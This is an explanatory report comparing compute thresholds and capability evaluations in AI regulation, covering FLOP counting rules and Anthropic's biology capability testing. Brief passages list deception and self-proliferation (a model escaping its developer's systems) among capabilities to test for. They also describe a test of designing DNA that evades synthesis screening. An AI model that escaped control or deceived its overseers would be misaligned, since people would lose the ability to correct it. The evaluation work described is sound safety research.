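# Capability Evaluations and Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation: What Each Reveals, When, at What Cost and by What Standard

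## What do the two measures measure, and what are they for?

Compute thresholds and capability evaluations are two ways of deciding which artificial intelligence (AI) models a safety rule covers and what their developers must do. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can find a flaw in a company's software and use it to break in. Governments have mostly based their rules on computation, while AI companies have based their own safety policies on capability tests.

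Both measures help regulators decide which AI models a rule should cover. Developers have released many thousands of models, and only a few could plausibly play a part in large-scale harm, such as a biological attack or the shutdown of a power grid. Covering every model would overload small firms, university labs and the regulator's own staff with paperwork. But if a rule covers "dangerous models" without defining the term, developers can't know whether it applies to them. Regulators need a test that gives an answer for each model, preferably including unfinished ones.

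The best-known test is the European Union AI Act's compute threshold, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP. (One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication; 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.) Nearly all models fall below this threshold, though the number above it is growing quickly. The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a count of 24 for the end of 2024 and a median forecast of 165 for the end of 2028. Its growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026.

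### How developers make a model, and where each measurement happens

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first large stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model, and software adjusts the parameters step by step until the model predicts the data well. A language model is pretrained mostly on text and learns to predict the next piece of it.

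Training compute is the total number of operations performed in training. The word "compute" can also refer to something different, the hardware and its speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. Actual training would take longer because it runs below the rated speed.

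A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but often doesn't answer questions usefully. Post-training, the further training that fixes this, includes fine-tuning on examples of particular tasks and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. A small increase in training compute at this stage can accompany a large change in what the model does. When Heim and Koessler looked in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Yet they cite estimates that post-training enhancements, a wider term that also covers tools and supporting software, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

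Scaffolding is supporting software that lets a model plan, use tools such as a web browser, and act over many steps. Adding it changes neither the model's parameters nor its training compute, but a model that could only describe a cyberattack may then be able to attempt one.

Deployment is when the developer makes the model available, in a product or through an interface for other programmers. Each answer the model then generates takes some computation, called inference compute, which a threshold on training compute does not count. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but across hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

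The compute figure comes early in this path. A developer can estimate it from the plans before pretraining starts and calculate the total when training ends. A recital of the AI Act includes post-training in that total, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out. A capability evaluation fits best near the end, once the developer has fine-tuned the model and given it tools, because people will use that version. Testing can start sooner, though. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing weaker predecessors before a big training run, to forecast what the new model might be able to do, and then testing the new model at regular intervals during the run. It also called for further tests before deployment, and for tests afterward because users find applications that no tester thought of and developers keep updating their models.

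### Two kinds of threshold, and two jobs

The 10^25 line is a compute threshold. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a rule or company policy requires more safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical one. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This assistance is judged against what the same novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. At the "High" level, OpenAI's policy requires stronger security and, before release, safeguards against misuse.

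Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold, which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Its safeguards include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, controls on who gets exemptions from that screening, and security measures.

A training run either passes 10^25 FLOP or doesn't, but "meaningful assistance" to a novice is a description in words, so somebody has to decide which tests, and which scores on them, amount to it. Sometimes the tests don't settle the matter. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High, in its Astra model. That is a legitimate result of an evaluation, and a policy with capability thresholds has to provide for it.

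These examples also serve different purposes. The EU uses its threshold to select models for scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. OpenAI uses its threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs. A threshold can serve either purpose, but the consequences of a mistake differ between the two.

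If a harmless model is selected, its developer spends time and money on tests and reports and then carries on, but a dangerous model that is missed may never be examined. Selection therefore calls for a cheap, early and unambiguous measure, with a threshold low enough to err towards examining too many models. Decisions about safeguards require more accuracy, because a mistake could severely limit a useful product, keep it off the market, or give the public access to a model that can advise on weapons. Other regulators also divide the work this way. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the ecological risk thoroughly.

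AI rules usually use compute to select models and capability to set safeguards, but they don't have to. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US agencies to identify "covered frontier models" with a classified benchmark of cyber capability, for a voluntary scheme of early government access. It contains no compute figure. Conversely, crossing the AI Act's compute threshold immediately triggers at least one safeguard, because developers must then protect the model against theft and intrusion.

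### Risk, capability and compute

Regulators ultimately care about risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Regulators in other industries limit it directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. A similar threshold for AI might require that a system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

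In principle, risk thresholds are the best kind, and Koessler and colleagues agree. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the probabilities they require for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is tolerable, work out how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

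Capability is only one of the things that determine risk. A model that helps chemists find new medicines might also help somebody find new toxins, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on who has access to the model, what they intend and are able to do, and how well society can respond. Capability also differs from propensity, a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully, which Shevlane and colleagues wanted to test separately. As a cautious shortcut, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it turns out to pursue harmful aims.

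The shortcut makes capability tests usable in a rule without a forecast of human behaviour. Koessler and colleagues object that companies setting capability thresholds mostly consider whether a harm is possible and give little attention to how likely it is. That can make the thresholds stricter than the risk warrants.

Compute is an even less direct measure of risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of three correlations. More training compute goes with lower loss (the model's average error in predicting data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The link between compute and loss is fairly smooth, and researchers call the regularities scaling laws. The later links are less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test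 until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a near miss. Even if they are right, a regulator who knew only the compute figure would have struggled to guess which side of the jump a model was on.

The compute figure is still a useful proxy for capability, according to Epoch AI, because it is linked to benchmark scores. But it measures an input to the model, whereas a capability evaluation tests what the resulting model can do.

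### Where the two measures came from

Both measures took their present shape in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues published their paper that May, with 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. Existing tests of models mostly covered problems such as bias, toxic language and falsehoods. The paper called for tests of abilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths. It listed nine kinds, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", the ability to break out of the developer's systems and keep running elsewhere. Some of this testing had already begun.

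Companies wrote the idea into policy within months. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), and OpenAI published its first framework that December. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

Compute thresholds entered government policy on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences. It defined the "dual-use foundation models" it targeted partly by what they could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Compute was not part of that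 definition, and the 10^26 figure applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House (2025) later reported to Congress.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, takes the same approach. It classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as amended to July 2026, still includes that threshold. Both the US and EU drafters were targeting capability and used training compute as a proxy for it. They probably had little choice, because testing for dangerous capabilities was still new in 2023, and they could write a number into a legal text.

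### Five points of comparison

How well compute works as a stand-in, and when testing should replace it, depends on how much a regulator can learn from a result about the harm a model could do, when the result arrives, and what it costs. These factors do not all favor the same measure. A warning before training gives a developer time to secure its computers against theft, while a warning just before release comes after the developer has spent the money and the model exists. Developers already estimate their computation to budget for it, whereas someone has to design, run and pay for a capability test.

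A measure is standardised if two competent people measuring the same model would get the same answer. Compute isn't clearly better on this point, because the field has no agreed standard for counting training operations either. Heim and Koessler don't think the details of the count matter much while the computation in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. The two measures also differ in what an outsider needs to check them. A cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Confirming a capability result requires access to the model itself, which usually has to come from the developer.

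## How is training compute counted, and how settled is the method?

Developers estimate training compute either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the chips they used and how long they ran them. The arithmetic is simple, and the two estimates are usually within a factor of two of each other. Deciding which computation to count is harder, and totals calculated under different published rules sometimes differ by a factor of ten.

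### Counting from the model's design

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, each token goes through a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass predicts the next token. The backward pass calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, so that the training software can adjust that parameter.

In the forward pass, the software multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass takes about four. Two carry the error back to the previous layer of the model, and two work out the parameter's own share of the error and add it up over a batch of examples. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

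training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

This shortcut leaves out some computation, mainly in "attention", the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention takes more computation as texts get longer. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that a fuller calculation for Llama gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the shortcut's result is only about 6% too low. Most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long. The study recommends the fuller formula for models trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

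Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model can cause a much bigger error. Much of such a model consists of separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the rest do no arithmetic for that token. A model might have 1 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for any one token, and be trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. Using all the parameters gives about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold.

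The smaller figure is correct, but a hurried reader could easily get the larger one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the parameter count in this formula as the total number, but offer the formula only for "some dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, the Commission has a more general method, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass and gives the smaller figure.

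### Counting from the hardware

The other method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

The last factor, called utilisation, is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

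The same arithmetic can check the figure for Llama. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which would take about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. At 20%, they would perform half as many in that time. The developer has logs of the utilisation its chips achieved, but an outsider has to guess it and can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so using the datasheet speed for the wrong precision doubles or halves the estimate. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and so does the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up. Erben and colleagues agree, because higher precision makes a model only marginally better for the same number of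 operations.

That rule may not fit more radical designs as well. In BitNet models, the parameters take so few values that additions replace the multiplications, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. However, they derived that number from energy use rather than a count of operations.

There is no agreement on which method is better. The Forum considers the design-based formula more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and captures all the computation, whatever the training technique. With this method, however, if the rules exclude some of the work, the developer can't easily separate it from other work that ran on the same chips at the same time.

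The two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across the 23 models with enough published detail to use both. Erben and colleagues would require both methods and take the geometric mean of the estimates, although an annex to their study specifies the harmonic mean. The Commission lets developers choose which method to use.

### Does training after pretraining count?

In 2024 Heim and Koessler gave several reasons for leaving post-training out of the compute count. Scaling laws describe pretraining, so they saw no empirical basis for a rule that uses a combined total. Fine-tuning used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so it hardly changed the total. They also thought counting it would be impractical, because developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at companies that did not build it, and each version would need a new count and perhaps a new report.

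The EU and California decided otherwise. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward its threshold of 10^26 operations.

The 1% figure was reasonable for its time. Erben and colleagues roughly estimated that the stage in which Llama 3.1 405B learned from example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again about 1% of pretraining. Reinforcement learning for reasoning has changed the proportions. In this training, the model writes out long attempts at problems, for example in mathematics or programming, and receives a reward for those that succeed. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, gives two early figures. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reinforcement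 learning took about one-fifth as much compute as pretraining. For OpenAI's o1, Epoch AI's best guess was less than 10% of the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on.

Both models are now about two years old. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning that started at 10% of pretraining compute would catch up in about four to seven months. The pace can't have lasted much longer than that, because the next tenfold increase would require more than five times the developer's entire training budget. Developers seldom publish the split, so outsiders have to infer the share for the leading models of 2026, but it is unlikely to still be close to 1%.

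So the argument from size no longer holds. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining exceeds the EU threshold if its developer adds reinforcement learning in R1-Zero's proportion. If the two stages use equal compute, any model with more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining exceeds it.

Heim and Koessler's point about scaling laws has held up better. An operation used for reasoning training can improve a model much more than one used for further pretraining, so the total combines operations with different effects. That is a good reason to be wary of the total, but I don't think it justifies leaving reinforcement learning out of the count.

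The burden of recounting depends on how a rule treats small changes. The Forum, for example, would limit it by having developers report only the best variant of each model in a six-month period.

Heim seems to have changed his view on this question. He is a co-author, with Erben, of the 2025 study, which counts all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, including post-training. The study notes that its authors don't necessarily agree with every claim in it, and that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

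Reinforcement learning is also harder to count than pretraining, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts, and the formula with the 6 covers only the tokens the model learns from. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the resulting positions were useful mainly for training that program. The Commission's general rule that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities supports counting it too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU's threshold regime nor the revoked American one imposed any obligation for answers generated after release.

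### Synthetic data, distillation, discarded runs and merged models

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. The Commission counts the computation used to generate it, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100.

Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the generating model has three times as many active parameters as the model being trained, generating a token takes as much compute as training on it. If the developer then keeps only one sample in ten, generation takes ten times as much compute as training. Synthetic data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4,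 which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme example.

Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse. Auditors would struggle to tell whether a model wrote a given text, let alone which model. Counting this compute would also treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. But Erben and colleagues acknowledged that a recital of the AI Act explicitly mentions synthetic data generation, which left the Commission little room to exclude it.

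In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, which is probably the most serious gap in the count. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If a developer could match that ratio today, the student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would count as only 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The exclusion is practical because nobody knows how to divide a teacher's training compute among all the models that learn from it. The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

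Discarded runs cause the least disagreement. The Commission, the Forum and Erben and colleagues all leave them out. A failed experiment contributes nothing directly to the final model's parameters, though researchers may learn from it.

Rules for counting the compute of merged models can give totals that differ by a factor of ten. Erben and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts model built from ten existing models, each of which took 10^25 FLOP to train. They would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to produce all the weights a developer combines, which seems to give 10^26. The Forum would also add everything up if the developer trains the combined model further. It counts models separately if they only work side by side, like a chatbot and its safety filter.

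Adding up the training compute of combined models overstates their capability, because ten combined models are unlikely to be as capable as a single model trained with ten times the compute. But counting only the largest model would let a developer hide compute by combining many models of similar size, as Erben and colleagues admit.

### The permitted error, and later amendments

The Commission accepts any method of estimation if the developer's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must document their assumptions and report the figure to two significant digits. The Forum's narrower tolerance applies to shortcuts in the calculation, which together must change the total by less than 5%. Both leave out recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result, so a developer using the hardware method may have to subtract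 recomputation from its total.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The counting rules appear not to have changed since. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists changes such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, but none to how compute is counted. The summary dates the guidelines to 2026, whereas the European Commission's page gives 18 July 2025. The EU's AI Office has also published answers to frequently asked questions on compute thresholds and modified models, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

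### When another company modifies the model

If the original developer keeps training a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total. Another company that modifies the model becomes a "provider", with its own legal duties, if the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama, enough to put a new model over the EU threshold, without becoming a provider under this test. For the mixture-of-experts model, the limit is about 10^24 FLOP.

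If the modifying company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is one-third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class. If Meta had kept Llama's details secret, the limit for modifying it could have been about a quarter of what it is now.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a fixed limit for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations, along with a minimum cost of $10 million, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. That limit was 30% of the training compute of a model at the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations,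 but only 3% for a model ten times larger.

A company that crosses the one-third line has to document only its own changes, unless the original model is in the systemic-risk class, in which case the company also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will stay below the line, as would even reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's, at one-fifth of pretraining. The one-third rule doesn't test whether a modification below the line can still change what a model is able to do.

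### How much does the ambiguity matter near a threshold?

With a 30% margin of error, a model with reported compute between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the EU threshold. Large training runs are growing fourfold a year, so a 30% error is equivalent to only a little over two months of growth. The average gap between the two counting methods is equivalent to about three months, leaving out reinforcement learning that uses as much compute as pretraining to six, and the disagreement over merged models to about 20.

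If that growth has continued, the largest models of 2026 should be far above 10^25, so arithmetic errors won't decide whether the rules cover them. Such errors will also have little effect on the regulator's workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, and that threefold range matters more than a 30% error in each model's compute count.

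For a smaller developer near the threshold, the details of how compute is counted can decide whether it has to evaluate its model and report incidents. The law allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and allows a developer above it to argue that its model doesn't belong in that class. The CADE Project reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. Many borderline cases may therefore be settled in those discussions.

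In the mixture-of-experts example, a regulator would learn more by asking about any teacher model it learned from than by asking for a more precise compute count. Pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer had used the same amount again for reinforcement learning and a quarter as much for synthetic data, the total would be about 6.7 × 10^24, and even a 30% underestimate would leave it below the threshold. But if the model had learned from a teacher that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the official count would include none of the teacher's training compute.

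## How is a capability evaluation carried out on a fine-tuned model?

Testers begin a capability evaluation by choosing a harm and describing how somebody could use a model to cause it. They work out what the model would have to be able to do, and choose tasks they can score as a proxy for that ability. Then they pick a version of the model, get the best performance they can out of it, and compare the result with what people achieve. Finally, someone decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, usually with some allowance for what the tests missed.

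Anthropic's 2026 biology tests are a good case to follow because the company publishes many of the scores and made two different decisions that autumn. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not reached the higher threshold.

### From a harm to a set of tasks

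Anthropic describes two routes to a catastrophe with such weapons. In the first, people with a basic technical background obtain or make a known weapon and use it. Their obstacle is a lack of fairly ordinary scientific knowledge and skill. In the second, a well-resourced team develops a new weapon. This team has plenty of knowledge and skill but would still need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

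Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, calls the thresholds for these two obstacles CB-1 and CB-2. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help the first group. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the specialist the second group lacks.

Both routes have many steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attempt. If a plan has ten steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 80%, the chance of completing the plan rises to about 11%. But if one step has a 5% chance of success and the model doesn't improve it, the chance of completing the plan can't exceed 5%, even if the model makes the other nine certain. For this reason Anthropic studies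 whether a model can help someone through long, multi-step work, and doesn't rely on single questions and answers.

Testers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use substitute tasks. For CB-1, Anthropic uses two long virology tasks in which the model designs a process for acquiring a pathogen. It also uses the Virology Capabilities Test, which has multiple-choice questions that include images, and a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that would get past screening at DNA synthesis companies. For CB-2, the model designs RNA sequences and predicts how changes to a virus's outer shell affect it. In another exercise, biologists use the model to plan a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. This exercise requires some of the same planning and research skills as designing a weapon, but its product is harmless.

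A stand-in test can turn out to be a poor measure of the capability it represents. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. The automatic grader can reject approaches that might be valid and pass designs that would never produce a functioning virus. Running the test more times would make the score more precise but wouldn't correct these grading errors.

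### Choosing the version and bringing out its ability

A developer saves many snapshots of a model during training. The final one matters most because customers will use it, but testers who wait for it have little time before the release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. METR was testing AI research ability, not biology, on a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

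Testers also have to decide how to handle refusals. A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer, but only the second lacks the ability. Developers therefore make a "helpful-only" version, without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for most of the work with human participants and for several of the CB-1 scores. The snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions. The automated CB-2 tests used the final version.

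The same reasoning applies to safeguards that sit outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A test of Fable would mostly measure how well the safeguards work.

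Testers next try to bring out the model's full ability before scoring it, a step called elicitation. They can fine-tune the model on examples of the kind of task it will face, so that it learns the format and what a good answer looks like. They can also give it scaffolding and tools, such as web search or a place to run code, and let it try a task more than once.

Repeated attempts greatly affect the score. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64% of the time. Which figure testers should report depends on the harm. Someone breaking into a computer finds out immediately whether an attack has worked and can discard the failures. With a biological design, each check might take weeks in a laboratory, so the score for a single attempt is closer to what the user would experience.

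Testers also limit how much inference compute the model can use. In the RNA design task, Anthropic gave models one million tokens, access to a GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models) and two hours of tool use. A million tokens from Fable 5.1 costs about $50. The human participants were told to spend no more than two or three hours, so the limit allows a reasonable comparison between the model and a person.

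It is much less useful for finding the most the model can do. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a protein design project in which Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, or roughly 2,500 hours on an Nvidia H100. Protein design involves trying a great many candidates, so the two budgets aren't directly comparable. Still, CB-2 concerns a "well-resourced team", which would spend more than $50.

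### Human baselines and safety margins

A model's raw score means little until evaluators know how people do on the same test. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic's baseline for the RNA task comes from 57 people at the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and a weaker group would have made the same model look more dangerous.

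The safety margin allows for abilities that the tests missed and for improvements after release. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can be equivalent to as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute, which suggests that the margin should be large. One way to build in a margin is to act at a score below an alarming one. Another is to presume that a model has crossed the threshold unless the tests can rule it out.

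Anthropic took the second approach with Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* (2025) for that model reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave the degree of help its policy then called ASL-3, and that it released the model with the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic still treats CB-1 this way. For CB-2, however, it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold, but added a safety margin by restricting access to some of the model's biology research abilities.

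### What benchmarks, experts and trials can each show

Automated benchmarks are the easiest tests to repeat. A developer can run them on every snapshot, with hundreds of attempts at each task, to see whether ability is rising. But they only work for tasks that software can grade, and small changes to a test can change which model scores higher. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version of the virology test and 0.55 on an updated version, while Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59.

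Benchmarks can also become too easy. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish a bound without harder tasks. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that conclusion rested partly on other evidence, including information from Anthropic.

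Expert red-teaming covers work that software can't grade. In Anthropic's version, specialists in biology or chemical defence try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. They then rate how much the model helped, from 0 to 4, and how feasible the result is, from 0 to 3. An expert can notice when a plan that looks complete depends on an invented dose figure. Mythos 5.1 made errors of this kind, and it tended to dismiss practical obstacles until users challenged it.

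Experts disagree, though, and there usually aren't many of them. Two of the chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it 0, the score for a model no more useful than a textbook or simple web search. The outcome also depends on the user. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. A red team of specialists can therefore overestimate what a novice would achieve with the same model.

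Blind grading removes the bias that can come from knowing which model produced an answer. In a separate chemistry exercise, Kamber (2026), in *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses*, had three professors review routes for making complex molecules without knowing which Claude model had proposed each one. The professors' groups had not yet published their own syntheses, so the models could not have learned the answers from papers. Two of the professors compared the work to that of early-stage graduate students. Each model had one attempt at each molecule and no access to the literature, so the results are better evidence of the models' minimum capability than of their limits.

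A controlled trial measures how much the model helps people, often called uplift, which the other two methods can only estimate. The testers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' results. This method matches the wording of the CB-1 threshold most closely, because that threshold is about helping people. Anthropic included two uplift trials in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. It says it may omit such trials for models that don't advance the frontier of capability.

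Small trials often can't show whether the model helps. If three of 15 people succeed without the model and six of 15 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but a gap at least that large would appear about 43% of the time even if the model made no difference. Larger trials take longer to organise, especially if the novices work in a real laboratory, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results appear.

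Every team in the crop defence exercise had the model, so the exercise was not a controlled trial. Seven of the nine participants who worked with Mythos 5.1 said the task would have been impossible without it. Their judgement is useful, but nobody tested it by attempting the task without the model.

### The lower threshold and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's decision about Opus 5.5 and CB-1 depended heavily on earlier models. It had already treated several as having reached the threshold, including Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5. On the two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored far above the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. On the DNA screening test, it met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, while even the mark for "low concern" requires all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model's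 capabilities "may cross" the threshold and that it was difficult to say so with full confidence.

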